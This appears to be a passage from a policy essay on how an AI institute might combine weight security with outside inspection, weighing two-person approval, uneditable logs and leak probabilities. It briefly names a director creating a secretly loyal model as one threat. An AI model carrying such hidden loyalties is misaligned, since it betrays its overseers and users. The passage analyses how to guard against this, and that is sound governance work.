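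The third option is to build both systems together. They would share much of their equipment. Requiring two engineers to approve any change to the weights hinders a thief and makes it harder for the director to create a secretly loyal model. A log that nobody at the institute can edit helps against all six adversaries if someone outside keeps a copy. 80,000 Hours recommends internal security and model audits as remedies for concentrated power.

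The two systems do interfere with each other. Secrecy hampers inspection, as the METR redactions show, and Zaidi and Dafoe, also reviewed by Hatz, think it can damage both an organisation's own decisions and the trust that cooperation needs. Inspection adds insiders who could leak the weights. If each of the ten engineers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 1%. Adding six inspectors with the same access and the same chance of leaking would raise it to about 1.6%.

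The institute can avoid most of that increase because inspectors rarely need the weights. They can do much of their work on the institute's own machines, using the hashes, the list of users and the logs. A spy could still use those records to learn how the institute guards the model and what its users are researching. Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, as Hatz describes it, found that giving help with complex technology requires a high degree of trust for much the same reason.

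It therefore seems best to build safeguards and security together, unless the weights are already on a poorly protected server. In that case, the institute should move them immediately and negotiate with inspectors afterwards. Otherwise, it should settle the inspectors' access before it trains the model, while it still needs money from the governments that want the promise about weapons. Once the institute has a system that everyone wants to use, those governments will have less to bargain with, and the host government will have more reason to keep their inspectors out.
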